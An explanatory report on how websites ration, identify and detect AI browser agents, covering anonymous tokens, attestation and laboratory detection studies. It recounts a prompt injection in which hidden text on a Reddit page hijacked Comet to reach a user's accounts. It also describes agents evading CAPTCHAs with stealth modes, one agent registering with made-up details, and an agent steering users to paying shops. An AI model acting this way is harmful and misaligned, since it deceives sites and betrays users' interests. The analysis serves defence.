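In an earlier version of the W3C draft, W3C TAG, the consortium's architecture group, wrote that a user agent must put its user's interests above those of the company that made it. An agent that steered its users towards shops that paid its operator would fail this test and lose its claim to be treated like a browser. Neither the shop nor the user can easily tell whether an agent is doing this.

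Cloudflare's objection that an agent "can do what no User could" is partly about stamina and partly about hijacking. Brave showed how serious hijacking can be with a demonstration in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page containing hidden instructions, and the attacker gained access to the user's Perplexity account and Gmail messages. Educated Guesswork points out that ordinary browser flaws can be just as damaging, and raises the question of whether Amazon also worries about browser makers that are slow to fix them. The harm is comparable, but the likelihood is less so. Attacks that take over an ordinary browser are valuable, and criminals have better uses for them than shopping fraud, whereas hiding text on a web page could cost much less.

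Finally, one operator may be behind millions of visits. Google is too, through Chrome, and we don't regard those visits as Google's, but Chrome doesn't choose what people buy. If a faulty update made Muse double every order, thousands of shops would receive bad orders on the same day and would want to know whom to contact. That is a good reason to identify the operator, and doing so doesn't require any information about the user.

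### From one errand to hundreds of sessions

The comparison with a browser works well for a local agent that acts once. When the customer asks Comet to reorder printer ink, the shop sees the usual device and account and receives one order. Perplexity says its assistant can't log in to Amazon by itself and needs the user's further approval to buy anything. The remaining risk is that something on the page misleads the agent. The shop can reduce that risk by sending customers a confirmation of any unusual order, whether or not an agent placed it.

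Perplexity's comparison of Comet to Safari is much less convincing when applied to a cloud agent that runs hundreds of sessions. Perplexity argues in its brief that a Comet user's visit to Amazon is no more a visit by Perplexity than a Safari user's visit is one by Apple. This argument relies on the fact that Perplexity's computers never contact Amazon, whereas a cloud agent's visits do come from its operator's computers.

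Perplexity now has a cloud agent, Computer, that can work on a task for hours or even months, according to Fortune (2026). By contrast, the assistants it described in 2025 acted only on a user's specific request. Other companies rent out cloud browsers in bulk. TollBit (2025), which sells publishers tools for charging AI companies, says these visitors look just like human traffic to publishers.

Where an agent runs shouldn't alone decide whether it must announce itself, because someone who uses a cloud agent to book one flight asks no more of the airline than a Comet user does. The number of sessions matters more. Suppose a flat-hunter's cloud agent opens three hundred sessions on a lettings site and requests a viewing in each. The user-agent tradition developed around one person at one screen, so it offers little guidance here. The site has good reason to ask for some sign that the sessions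 belong together, so that it can limit them, but it doesn't need the flat-hunter's name until someone is coming to see a flat.

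## The case for checking permission and conduct instead of identity

People who take the third position think sites should check permission and conduct instead of identity. They generalise from cases like the lettings site, where three hundred viewing requests would cause just as much trouble if a person had typed them all. The site needs to hold each flat-hunter to a reasonable number of requests, and knowing that software sent them doesn't help much with that.

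### Wanted bots and unwanted humans

Cloudflare's blog post *Moving past bots vs. humans* (April 2026) sums up this view by pointing out that there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans". A search engine's crawler brings a shop customers, while someone paid to write fake reviews can do it by hand in an ordinary browser. Cloudflare thinks that, rather than whether a visitor is human, site owners want to know things such as whether traffic is part of an attack, whether a crawler sends back enough visitors to justify its load, and whether someone is manipulating the adverts.

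Cloudflare's post sorts traffic by how much privacy its senders need. Large platforms that make millions of requests need less privacy and can identify themselves, so Web Bot Auth suits them. People at home make few requests each and expect anonymity. Cloudflare groups AI assistants with people at home because it sees no meaningful difference between an assistant booking concert tickets for someone and that person booking them directly.

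That is hard to reconcile with a position paper Cloudflare published later in the year, in which Bryan Becker wants sites to recognise both the agent and a pseudonymous user. They differ partly because they deal with different problems. The April post is mostly about load and abuse, where it matters little whether a person or an agent is clicking. Becker also worries about disputed purchases, where it matters more. "Human or bot?" is still quite close to the right question for a site funded by adverts, which needs to know that somebody sees them. The April post acknowledges this need and accepts that detecting automation is still critical.

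### The rate-limit trilemma

A server that can handle 100 requests a second and receives 200 has to drop half of them. If it can't tell its visitors apart, it can only drop them at random. Limiting each visitor separately would be fairer, but then the server needs a way to stop a visitor who has reached the limit from coming back as a new one. Cloudflare argues that a system for doing this can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but only two of the three at once.

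The web is decentralised and anonymous by default. Anybody can visit a ticket seller's site without giving a name or getting anyone's approval. If the seller blocks a tout's account, the tout opens another with a clean record, so nobody is held accountable.

"Log in with" buttons let people use an account from one company on other sites. This system is decentralised and accountable, since any site can add a button and a ban has some effect when a new account takes effort to get. But visitors lose anonymity, because they have to register and the company that provides the login learns which sites they use.

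An anonymous and accountable system has to record each visitor's behaviour without knowing who the visitor is. Someone must also make sure that nobody gets a second clean record. If anyone could do that job, a tout would do it and issue themselves clean records, so the system needs rules about who can be trusted to do it, and those rules make it less decentralised. Cloudflare knows of no widely deployed system that keeps visitors both anonymous and accountable. The closest precedent it offers is the certificate system behind HTTPS, in which shared rules hold websites, rather than their visitors, to account.

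The trilemma is an unproven rule of thumb, and Cloudflare hopes to get around it. In the same post, Cloudflare calls decentralisation mandatory on the open web, asks for both anonymity and accountability, and admits that nobody fully knows how to build a system with all three.

### How an anonymous token works

An anonymous credential is a token that proves a fact about its holder without revealing who the holder is. The established version, Privacy Pass, dates from 2018. According to Mozilla's *PACT*, it was originally designed to spare users of Tor, a network that hides their IP addresses, from Cloudflare's repeated CAPTCHAs.

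Cloud agents create a similar problem, because thousands of users share one operator's addresses. A site that blocks an attacker's address may also block everyone who only wanted a pizza. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how tokens could separate them:

1. The user logs in to the agent's operator, which checks that they haven't used up their allowance.
2. The user's software makes up a random string of 32 bytes and disguises it, or "blinds" it, with a second random number.
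3. An issuer signs the disguised string with its private key and sends it back, without ever seeing the original.
4. The software removes the disguise, which leaves the original string with a valid signature. The two together are the token.
5. The agent hands the token to a site. The site checks the signature and checks that it hasn't seen this string before.

Step 4 is surprising because altering a signed message normally ruins the signature. One version of Privacy Pass relies on a property of RSA, a common signature method. The issuer's public key consists of two numbers, N and e, and its private key is a number d that reverses the effect of e. In simplified form, the software sends the issuer m·rᵉ mod N, where m is the string and r is the disguise. To sign this, the issuer raises it to the power d, which gives mᵈ·r. The software divides by r and keeps mᵈ, an ordinary signature on m.

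The issuer can't match the token to the request afterwards, even if it compares records with the site, because for any string there is some r that would have produced the request it saw. Patton (2026), in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, notes that this protection doesn't depend on any computation being difficult. Someone with a powerful quantum computer could forge new tokens but still couldn't link old tokens to their owners.

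The protection covers only the token, so the site still sees the visitor's IP address, cookies and any login, and may be able to link visits through them. Privacy Pass is a finished standard, and Cloudflare processes billions of its tokens a day, mostly for services that hide their users' IP addresses.

### Spending a hundred tokens

Suppose an operator gives each user 100 tokens a day, and each viewing request uses one. The flat-hunter's agent sends 60 requests to one lettings site, 30 to a second and 10 to a third, and then has to stop until the next day. Sending 300 requests would take three days.

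The first site receives 60 valid tokens and can't tell whether they came from one flat-hunter or sixty, so it can't enforce its own, lower limit per person. If it decides after ten requests that the agent is a nuisance, it can't cancel the agent's remaining tokens.

Two newer designs try to fix this. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026) specifies one of them, known as ARC. The issuer gives the user a single credential, and the software derives tokens from it for each site. With a limit of 100, the agent could send at most 100 requests to each of the three sites. Issuing ARC credentials also takes less computing time. In Cloudflare's tests, a server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue a credential good for 1,000 visits, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 single-use tokens of a fast existing type.

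ARC now looks unlikely to go any further. The IETF working group stopped work on it on 22 July 2026, and the draft expired in September. The group couldn't find an attractive version whose tokens would stay unlinkable if someone built a powerful quantum computer. With such a computer, a site could link tokens it had recorded years earlier.

The other design, Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), gives the user a hidden balance of credits. At each visit, the software proves that the balance is high enough without revealing it. To rule out a negative balance, the software proves that it holds ones and zeros that encode the balance in binary. The site then deducts credits for the visit and returns a new token for the remainder.

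A lettings site could charge one credit to open a listing and ten to request a viewing. A flat-hunter's agent with a 100-credit token could request ten viewings, or open fifty listings and request five. If the agent misbehaves, the site doesn't return a token. Only one request can use the token at a time, according to Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, so the agent couldn't run three hundred sessions in parallel on it. The site could enforce its limit without learning which sessions belonged together.

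ACT is at an earlier stage than Privacy Pass. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) sets out the cryptography, and *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) fits it to Privacy Pass. Both are individual drafts from February that expire on 17 August. In the basic design, the issuer and the site need the same private key, so a token from one company can't be used at an unrelated site.

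### Vouching from one site to another

In June 2026 Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a project with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify to get around that restriction. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), an individual draft published on 6 July, sets out a technical plan that separates vouching for people from limiting them.

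A business that knows something scarce about a person, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number, can act as an "anchor" and give that person's browser a one-time endorsement. The lettings site chooses which anchors it trusts. The browser swaps an endorsement for a credential with a hidden balance, which the site raises or lowers according to how the visitor behaves. The site learns that one of its trusted anchors vouched for the visitor, but not which one. Mozilla points out that the site therefore can't tell a strong anchor from a weak one, so it has to start everyone at the level of access that the weakest anchor justifies.

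An agent can use its user's credential, in which case the user's standing suffers if the agent misbehaves. The site can't tell from the credential alone whether the person or the agent presented it. Schlesinger (2026) reports that participants at a workshop in May regarded AI agents in browsers as user agents, entitled to the same treatment as the browser. Sharing the user's credential fits that view and adds a penalty for bad conduct. Operators could instead vouch for their own agents separately, which would let sites treat those agents differently.

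Sites can also share a credential. Restaurants on the same booking service, for example, could use one to limit how many tables one diner holds across all of them, which would stop an agent from reserving five tables and cancelling four.

### A person somewhere behind it

Personhood credentials, which Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed in 2024, have stricter rules about who gets one. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential from it, then gives them one. The holder can prove to a site that they are a person without giving a name. They appear under a different pseudonym on each site, so two sites can't match their visits, but a forum that bans someone can keep them from returning under a new pseudonym. PACT's anchors provide a weaker guarantee, since one person may have a phone number, two subscriptions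 and several email accounts.

If the holder lends the credential to an agent, the cryptography still works. The site learns that a person is behind the visit, but not whether that person is watching or asked for this particular purchase. TechSpot similarly describes PACT's tokens as proof that a human is involved or that an agent is acting for one. This is enough for rationing viewing requests, because the limit applies to the person however many agents they use. It is little help to an airline that needs to confirm that its customer wants the non-refundable fare.

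### Device attestation

Another way to ration access is device attestation, in which hardware that the manufacturer built into a device certifies what software is running on it. Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal would have let websites request this certification for a visitor's browser, operating system and device. Google abandoned it in 2023 after loud public objections.

Mozilla argues that users would have lost control to both the attester, which would decide which devices and operating systems were acceptable, and the site, which would decide which browsers were. If sites accepted only approved browsers, hardly anyone could launch a new one.

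Since 2022, Apple has used a gentler version called Private Access Tokens, which combines attestation with Privacy Pass so that sites can't link a person's visits. Mozilla approves of the privacy protection but objects that the tokens still depend on Apple's rules about acceptable software. If many sites required them, people would need expensive hardware from a few manufacturers to use the web. Someone running Linux on an old laptop may follow a site's rules and still have no one to attest to their device.

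Attestation would also sort agents by where they run rather than by what they do. Claude for Chrome, running in a standard browser on a new laptop, would probably pass. A cloud agent on a rented server might fail, even if it were only booking one flight. Cloudflare suggests asking whether, under any new system, people could still build their own device and browser and use them to reach the web. It says the work should stop if attestation by particular manufacturers became the only workable signal.

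### Limits on the action itself

Tokens limit how much a visitor can do, but a single purchase can be disastrous. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, recommends protecting important actions with a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the result. These controls should apply whether or not the agent brings evidence of who runs it and what its user allowed. If it does, the service should check that evidence and keep a record.

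Suppose an airline customer sets a €200 cap on fares. The airline refuses a €380 fare, whoever clicked on it. Before charging for a €180 non-refundable fare, it sends a message to the customer's phone. It then sends a receipt and allows a day to cancel. The airline doesn't need to know whether an agent was involved. The same controls help when a thief has the password or the customer picks the wrong month.

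Loosemore advises services not to rely on detecting agents, since a local agent can look just like its user. Controls on the action are the strongest part of the third position, because they don't depend on agents cooperating or on new standards succeeding.

Confirmation requests have to reach the person somewhere the agent can't answer them. An agent that controls the browser can click a confirmation box itself, and one with access to the user's email could follow a link sent there. The extra step also inconveniences people who book by hand, which is a good reason to keep it for unusual or irreversible actions.

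Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show that such controls can work, but isn't sure they will suit benefits, health or housing. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400 percent after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. The objections came from people using AI rather than agents acting alone. Each person would presumably have answered "yes" to "are you sure?", so asking would not have reduced the number of objections the municipality had to read.

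### Who issues the tokens

The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) accepts most of the cryptography behind PACT but objects to the power it could give issuers. Google and Microsoft already have accounts for huge numbers of people, and Cloudflare both protects websites and hosts agents. All three could benefit if sites trusted only a few large issuers.

The post also describes how optional tokens could become nearly mandatory without anyone deciding that they should. At first, a token only lets its holder skip a CAPTCHA. As more visitors carry tokens, sites become more suspicious of those who don't, until a visitor without one can hardly get in. Archives, security researchers and people with unusual browsers would suffer first. Cloudflare concedes much of this in its April post, which warns that infrastructure built to let visitors prove something can end up being used to require that proof.

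PACT's designers have a partial answer. Each site chooses its own anchors, and Mozilla says visitors without endorsements could still use CAPTCHAs or logins. But sites need to know which anchors vouch for abusers, or they will accept only well-known ones. In the July draft, the section on measuring this is just a "TODO". Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge that whoever manages limits for many sites gains an advantage from scale. The ratchet is a prediction, but nothing in the design so far would prevent it.

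### What stops resale

Anyone who can lend a credential to an agent can also rent it to a stranger. If each person is allowed 100 requests a day, a ticket tout who wants to make 5,000 a day has to rent credentials from fifty people. That costs more than opening fifty free accounts, but the tout may still find it worthwhile for a popular concert.

Collecting endorsements has the same effect. Schlesinger and colleagues give the total number of requests someone can make as X × E, where X is the number they can make before a site cuts off a credential and E is the number of endorsements they hold. If the site takes 20 requests to notice abuse, a tout with five endorsements gets 100. A site can reduce X by reacting faster, and anchors can reduce E by endorsing each person less often.

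To ration endorsements, an anchor has to count them against something that people can't easily replace. According to ai.rud.is, this is likely to lead back to hardware, and so to the problems of Web Environment Integrity. Phone numbers and paid subscriptions are alternatives, but criminals can buy those too. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), a draft that adapts MoLE to bots, adds that clients can pool their allowances if they visit different sites. These systems make resale more expensive but don't stop it. The added expense is often enough to deter spam, but it is much less effective against fraud.

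### What a victim gets

Suppose the flat-hunter's agent books ten viewings and nobody turns up. The lettings site can lower the credential's balance, which protects the next landlord. The landlords who lost an afternoon get nothing and can't find out who to complain to. Even if the anchor and the site both wanted to help, their token records wouldn't identify the flat-hunter, because the designers set out to prevent that.

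Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge this trade-off. Their system can limit a bot's requests, but it doesn't support blocklists of named bots or audits of what a particular bot did. The trusted intermediary that Chan and colleagues propose would help the landlords more, but it would create a record of names that someone could misuse or steal.

Victims are better off when an agent's task reveals a name. An airline, for example, has the passenger's details and a payment card, and a receipt and a right to cancel may settle the matter without anyone establishing who made the booking. If the customer denies having authorised the agent, the airline will need a record of what the customer delegated, and that record must be traceable to a person to hold up in a dispute.

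## Whether websites can detect agents that stay silent

A rule that agents must announce themselves is hard to enforce if websites can't detect the ones that stay silent. Publishers that want to charge agents for access, and shops that want extra confirmation before an agent pays, also need to detect them.

In laboratory tests published in 2026, three research teams distinguished agents from people with very few mistakes. The strongest evidence came from how visitors typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. But a free commercial defence that one of the teams tested caught only one agent in seven, and some of the laboratory success depended on conditions that a live site can't reproduce.

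### What gives an agent away

A detector can match a visitor to known software or check whether the visitor's details agree with one another. Both methods start with the IP address and can use more data as the visit goes on.

Fayolle and colleagues looked up their agents' IP addresses with a commercial reputation service, which classed 88 percent of the addresses used by ChatGPT Agent as belonging to data centres. The figure was only 1 or 2 percent for Skyvern and the cloud version of Browser Use, which go through residential proxies. A local agent has its user's address and good reputation. A good reputation can outweigh other signs of automation. Cloudflare's free Bot Fight Mode let in cURL, a download tool that named itself in its headers, and the team thinks this was because the requests came from a university.

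The Client Hello is most useful against cloud agents. ChatGPT Agent's listed 28 ciphers where Chrome's usually lists 15, and its JA4 code alone identified it every time. But the code can't distinguish a person using Chrome from an agent using the same copy of Chrome. Cipher order can also reflect the computer more than the visitor. The six agents in *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) fell into two groups by cipher order, probably because Chrome changes the order depending on whether the computer has special hardware for encryption.

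An agent can easily copy any one of a browser's HTTP headers, but keeping them all consistent is harder. Browsers send several headers with each request, including ones that indicate whether the request is for a page or an image and whether a user's click started it. Kang and colleagues found that 89 percent of Browser Use's requests combined these headers in ways that no ordinary browser would. AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, usually named different browsers in different headers. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT never stated a preferred language, and they reported "headless" Chrome, which runs without a visible window.

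Those three agents had nearly identical network traces, which Kang and colleagues attribute to shared infrastructure. The test setup may also explain the similarity, because the team ran the companies' computer-use models, which generally need someone else to supply the browser. A customer's own copy of Chrome has a window and states a preferred language, so a site that relied on the absence of these features would miss a local agent such as Claude for Chrome.

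Once the page has loaded, a script can read the browser's settings. Fayolle and colleagues found that Browser Use refused almost every permission a site can ask about, such as access to sensors or notifications, whereas Claude for Chrome and Skyvern looked more like a person's browser. Older automation tools such as Selenium set a flag showing scripts that a program is in control. A script can also reveal contradictions. Crawl4AI, an open-source crawler that uses a language model, gave an old browser version in its headers, but a script could read the real one.

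Behaviour takes longer to observe but reveals more. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Browser Use held each key down for about 10 milliseconds and pressed the next about 5 milliseconds later, or roughly 65 characters a second. Skyvern sometimes typed an answer, deleted it and typed an equivalent one, perhaps because its model had produced several versions. Skyvern and Manus, a cloud agent from Meta, often jumped straight to the part of the page they needed, probably because they could find it in the page's code. Agents that relied more on screenshots scrolled in short bursts. With all seven agents, the pointer appeared on the next button without moving there, whereas a person's mouse leaves a continuous trail.

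Many of these habits come from the harness rather than the language model. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, a common automation tool. Playwright sends commands straight to the browser, without the stream of small signals that a physical mouse produces. Their classifier recognised every agent session, even in tests that replaced the agent's mouse movements with recordings of real people's. Detecting an agent this way does not necessarily tell a site which model is making the decisions.

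### Three laboratory tests

All three teams report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a classifier's flags that are right) and recall (the share of real cases it finds). F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is close to 1 only when both are. These classifiers chose among labels such as "Comet", "Manus" and "human", and their scores average over all the labels. Confusing two agents therefore lowers the score in the same way as mistaking an agent for a person.

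Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum. They sent seven agents to it 1,000 times each: ChatGPT Agent, Atlas, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, producing 546 recordings. The team trained classifiers on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the rest. The classifiers achieved an F1 score of 0.82 using 418 browser traits and above 0.99 using 50 measures of behaviour.

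The same team then switched on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots and ran the agents again. Only Manus failed to get in, probably because it identifies itself and is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from the servers of Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, but those companies' agents completed their tasks anyway.

Fayolle and colleagues tested defences as well as classifiers. They built ten versions of a small website, one unprotected and the other nine each protected by a different defence or combination of defences. A visit counted as successful only if the visitor submitted a form. The team sent six agents to the sites: OpenClaw (an open-source agent that runs locally), Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, Browser Use, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern. For comparison, they also sent older scraping and automation tools and made 40 visits by hand.

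The Lille team used only technical traits, not typing or mouse movement. Its classifiers labelled 60 percent of visits correctly from the IP address and network, 45 percent from the JA4 code and 81 percent from both together. Browser traits raised the figure to 93 percent, and using all the evidence raised it to 99 percent.

Kang and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran six agents 30 times each and compared them with 30 people and three traditional crawlers. Their site included deliberately awkward pages, such as one where a button appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel, and a quiz whose answers had hidden labels that didn't match the visible text. Behaviour alone identified every agent and person correctly. But after a visitor's first three requests, which left little time to type or click, all the evidence together gave an F1 score just above 0.6.

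| Evidence used | Fayolle and colleagues (accuracy) | Wang and colleagues (F1) | Kang and colleagues (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address and network | 0.60 | – | – |
| Client Hello | 0.45 | – | 0.74 |
| HTTP headers | – | – | 0.79 |
| Timing of requests | – | – | 0.85 |
| Browser traits | 0.93 | 0.82 | – |
| Behaviour | – | above 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Everything the team collected | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

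The columns aren't directly comparable, because the teams tested different agents and chose different sets of labels. An average can also hide a weak result for one label. In the Amherst tests, timing scored 0.85 overall but only 0.54 for the "human" label, the lowest of any label.

### Why browser traits did better in Lille than in Davis

Wang and colleagues conclude that browser traits alone can't reliably identify agents, but Fayolle and colleagues classified 93 percent of visits correctly using them. Differences in the set-ups probably explain most of the disagreement.

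Five of the seven agents in Davis ran locally, and the team tested them on the same few computers. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome produced the same fingerprint on the MacBook. Atlas ran only on the MacBook, so most of the training examples with that fingerprint were labeled "Atlas", and the classifier gave all three agents that label. These errors account for much of the lost score. The other four agents each had their own fingerprints.

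The Lille team's study included more visitors that were easy to tell apart. ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern always ran on their operators' distinctive machines, the older automation tools could be identified by the control flag, and Crawl4AI altered its details. The study didn't include Atlas. Claude for Chrome and Browser Use shared laptops, but Claude inherited the user's cookies, while Browser Use started each session afresh and set its permissions differently.

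Neither study shows how well browser traits would separate agents from the public. The Davis students used their own computers and the local agents used the laboratory's, so a classifier could do well just by recognising the laboratory's machines. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents may well share fingerprints in practice. A student using the same browser on that MacBook would probably have had the same fingerprint as Claude for Chrome.

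In the Lille study, people and local agents used the same computers, which makes the comparison fairer. But there were only two computers, both running Linux, and the manual visits came from the researchers' own machines. Their classifier may have learned how the team configured each tool rather than how those tools appear on other people's computers.

### From the laboratory to a live website

The human samples were small and uniform. Wang and colleagues recruited only undergraduates, and Kang and colleagues had all 30 participants use one of the researchers' laptops to protect the participants' privacy. Live sites also have visitors who dictate text, let a password manager fill in forms or navigate by keyboard, and each of these can resemble something an agent does. Visitors on phones leave no mouse trail.

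Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, says the people its behavioural model wrongly flags tend to have opened a page, clicked one link and left. Such visits resemble those of agents, which also move the mouse sparsely and directly, often pausing for two or three seconds between movements. Visitors who know exactly what they want are therefore more likely to be mistaken for agents.

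Choudhary and colleagues had far more human data, from over 14,000 sessions, but it came from people solving CAPTCHAs. Their agent did other tasks, such as searching, scrolling and filling in forms. Some of the difference their classifier detected may therefore come from the tasks rather than from whether a person or an agent was doing them.

The classifiers were also tested only on kinds of agents included in their training data. In Davis, every visitor had to receive one of eight labels, so a new agent would be mislabeled, possibly as "human". Choudhary and colleagues trained four types of classifier to separate people from older kinds of bots, then tested them on agents. Three of the four classified 30 to 39 percent of the agent sessions as human. The fourth detected them all, but for reasons the team considers coincidental, such as missing scroll signals. After the team added agents to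 the training data as a separate category, the classifiers detected every agent session.

Classifiers also perform worse when the agents' task changes. When Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on two of their tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score using behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser traits brought the score back up to between 0.93 and 0.97, but the agents ran on the same computers in training and testing, which a live site couldn't count on.

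Amherst's perfect score may be partly due to the test site. Four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button that appeared on hover. The classifier's data included which pages each visitor had opened. An ordinary online shop would provide fewer such clues.

Detection also has to happen in time to be useful. In Davis, the classifier that used both kinds of evidence took about a minute to reach its best performance, and the one that used behaviour alone took about three. Most of the agents finished a task within three minutes. An airline might still detect an agent soon enough to ask for confirmation before taking a payment, but a newspaper would already have served the whole article.

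Newer versions have since replaced the agents tested in the Davis and Lille studies. Browser Use went from version 0.9.2 in the Davis tests to 0.11.9 by the end of the Lille tests. Kang and colleagues used newer models and saw different behavior. Their ChatGPT agent moved the pointer from one click to the next and typed its answers one character at a time, whereas the one in the Davis tests pasted them. The harness may explain this as well as the model. Either way, a detector trained on the Davis recordings would have relied on the wrong signs.

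Many live sites don't block even obvious automation. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited 10,000 popular websites with four differently configured automated browsers. Headless Chromium, which uses the open-source browser Chrome is built on, couldn't get into 15.2 percent of the sites, compared with about 7 percent for the other three. Bot detection caused 82 percent of the blocks. These were researchers' browsers rather than AI agents, and each visited each site once. Some sites may detect automation and allow it, or check for it only when someone logs in or pays.

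### When one visit in a hundred is an agent's

Even a very accurate detector can flag many people if agents are rare. Suppose a website receives 10,000 visits by agents and 990,000 by people. If its detector catches 99 percent of agents and wrongly flags 1 percent of people, it flags 9,900 of each, so half of its flags are wrong.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common agents are. If agents made 10 percent of visits, about 92 percent of flags would be correct, but if they made 0.1 percent, only 9 percent would be. Most sites don't know what share of their visits agents make, because the agents they would need to count look like people.

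A high laboratory score doesn't show that a detector will work as well on a real website, where agents may be much rarer. In a test with equal numbers of agents and people, this detector would have an F1 score of 0.99. On the example website, the same detector's precision falls to 0.50 and its F1 score to 0.66. Wang and colleagues had about 13 agent recordings for every human one, whereas the website has 99 human visits for every agent visit.

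For 99 percent of its flags to be right, the website would need a detector that wrongly flagged only about one person in 10,000. Small studies can't demonstrate a rate nearly that low. When a test finds no errors among n independent cases, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. The Davis test set contained about 109 human recordings, a fifth of the total, so even a perfect result would leave room for a false-alarm rate of nearly 3 percent. The real uncertainty is larger, because each student contributed several recordings.

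At a false-alarm rate of 3 percent, the example website would wrongly flag 29,700 people and catch 9,900 agents. A detection rate is therefore almost meaningless without a false-alarm rate. When Choudhary and colleagues used only the straightness of the pointer's path, their classifier caught every agent because it had learned to label every visitor an agent.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the airline treats flagged customers. A message asking them to confirm a purchase would take 9,900 people a few seconds to answer, while blocking them would lose the airline their business. The errors also affect some people more than others, since someone who always fills in forms with a password manager could set off the same alarm on every visit.

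### What CAPTCHAs still stop

Some agents can get past all the common tests. In Lille, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome (using Sonnet 4.5) submitted the form on all nine protected sites.

The other agents had mixed results. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 let in every agent in its ordinary mode except Skyvern. A CAPTCHA from Prosopo was the most effective single defence. It stopped Browser Use and Crawl4AI, and Skyvern ran out of time on it. Some agents found the right thing to click but couldn't click it. ChatGPT Agent passed Prosopo's test, but Turnstile, Cloudflare's alternative to a CAPTCHA, never finished checking it.

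The team also tried Anubis, which makes a visitor's browser solve a computational problem before the page opens. It stopped simple download programs, but every agent passed because agents use full browsers. For agents, Anubis mainly adds a little computation to each visit.

Some of the apparent failures were refusals. Claude for Chrome declined to attempt the Prosopo test 20 times, and Fayolle and colleagues counted those visits as blocked. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of AI use by people who answer online surveys, found that Claude refused on all 30 attempts to fill in a survey that explicitly asked for authentic human answers. In these cases, the test worked mainly because the agent's developer had chosen to respect it, and a site can't rely on that because other developers may not.

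Agents that neither passed nor gave up could behave strangely. Skyvern sometimes reloaded the page repeatedly, or went to Prosopo's own website and tried to open an account with made-up details. ChatGPT Agent sometimes visited the other test sites and clicked buttons there. A site owner who saw this in the logs would have little doubt that the visitor was software.

Some types of CAPTCHA are much harder for agents than others. *HLL* (2026), a benchmark from June, tested models on ten types of interactive CAPTCHA on pages with distractions. GPT-5.4 solved 70 percent overall. It solved every puzzle in five of the types, including distorted text, but only 22 percent of icon-selection puzzles and 26 percent of board-rearrangement puzzles. On a broader set of 225 puzzles of 20 types, *CaptchaAgent* (2026) solved 47 percent with an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Browser Use scored more than 20 percentage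 points lower with the same models.

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the remaining gaps have probably narrowed. Sites could respond with harder puzzles or more of them, but people have to solve them too, and Fayolle and colleagues warn that adding more and more CAPTCHAs may make a site considerably worse for its real visitors.

### Why stealth modes often backfire

Several agents offer a "stealth" mode meant to hide signs of automation. In the Lille tests, these modes often made agents easier to spot. For example, reCAPTCHA v3 let in Browser Use and Crawl4AI in their ordinary modes but blocked both in stealth mode.

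In its ordinary cloud mode, Browser Use connected through residential addresses, and the reputation service flagged 2 percent of them for abuse. In stealth mode, it connected from data centres, and the service flagged 98 percent of those addresses. Fayolle and colleagues couldn't tell whether the use of data centres was deliberate or a mistake. Crawl4AI's stealth mode changed some of the browser's details but not others, which left combinations that real browsers rarely have. It also reported a permission setting that doesn't exist in the web standard.

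Stealth did help Crawl4AI get past Cloudflare's blocking tools, which stopped it in its ordinary mode but not in its two disguised modes. Stealth made little difference to the JA4 fingerprints.

These results show how well particular products worked in February 2026, not that disguise must fail. Kang and colleagues expect that if an agent disguises only some of its traits, its traits will contradict each other. But they haven't tested their detector against an agent that adapts to it, and they acknowledge that it couldn't identify an agent that imitated a person perfectly.

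### Local agents and the arms race

Local agents are the hardest to detect because most of the technical evidence belongs to the user. When Fayolle and colleagues combined IP addresses with JA4 codes, their classifier identified every cloud agent but still confused the local ones. To detect local agents, websites must therefore rely on browser settings, which may be the user's own, and behaviour.

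Behaviour is also a less clear signal in hybrid sessions, when a person hands over to an agent partway through. CHEQ, which sells bot detection, points out that the session and the IP address stay the same. A detector that classifies the whole session mixes the person's mouse movements with the agent's, while one that classifies a few seconds at a time has less evidence for each decision. A shop may only need to know whether the person or the agent was in control when the order went through.

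Defenders have moved towards detecting agents by their behaviour since the Davis team found that Cloudflare caught one agent in seven. Cloudflare's *Introducing Precursor* describes a script that records pointer movement, key presses, changes of focus and whether the page is visible, and sends the data back at regular intervals. Lee and Elmore counted 206 million Precursor evaluations in one day across 73,438 Cloudflare zones (roughly, individual websites). The Davis result is therefore a poor guide to what Cloudflare can detect now. The new figures measure how widely Cloudflare uses Precursor, but they don't measure its accuracy.

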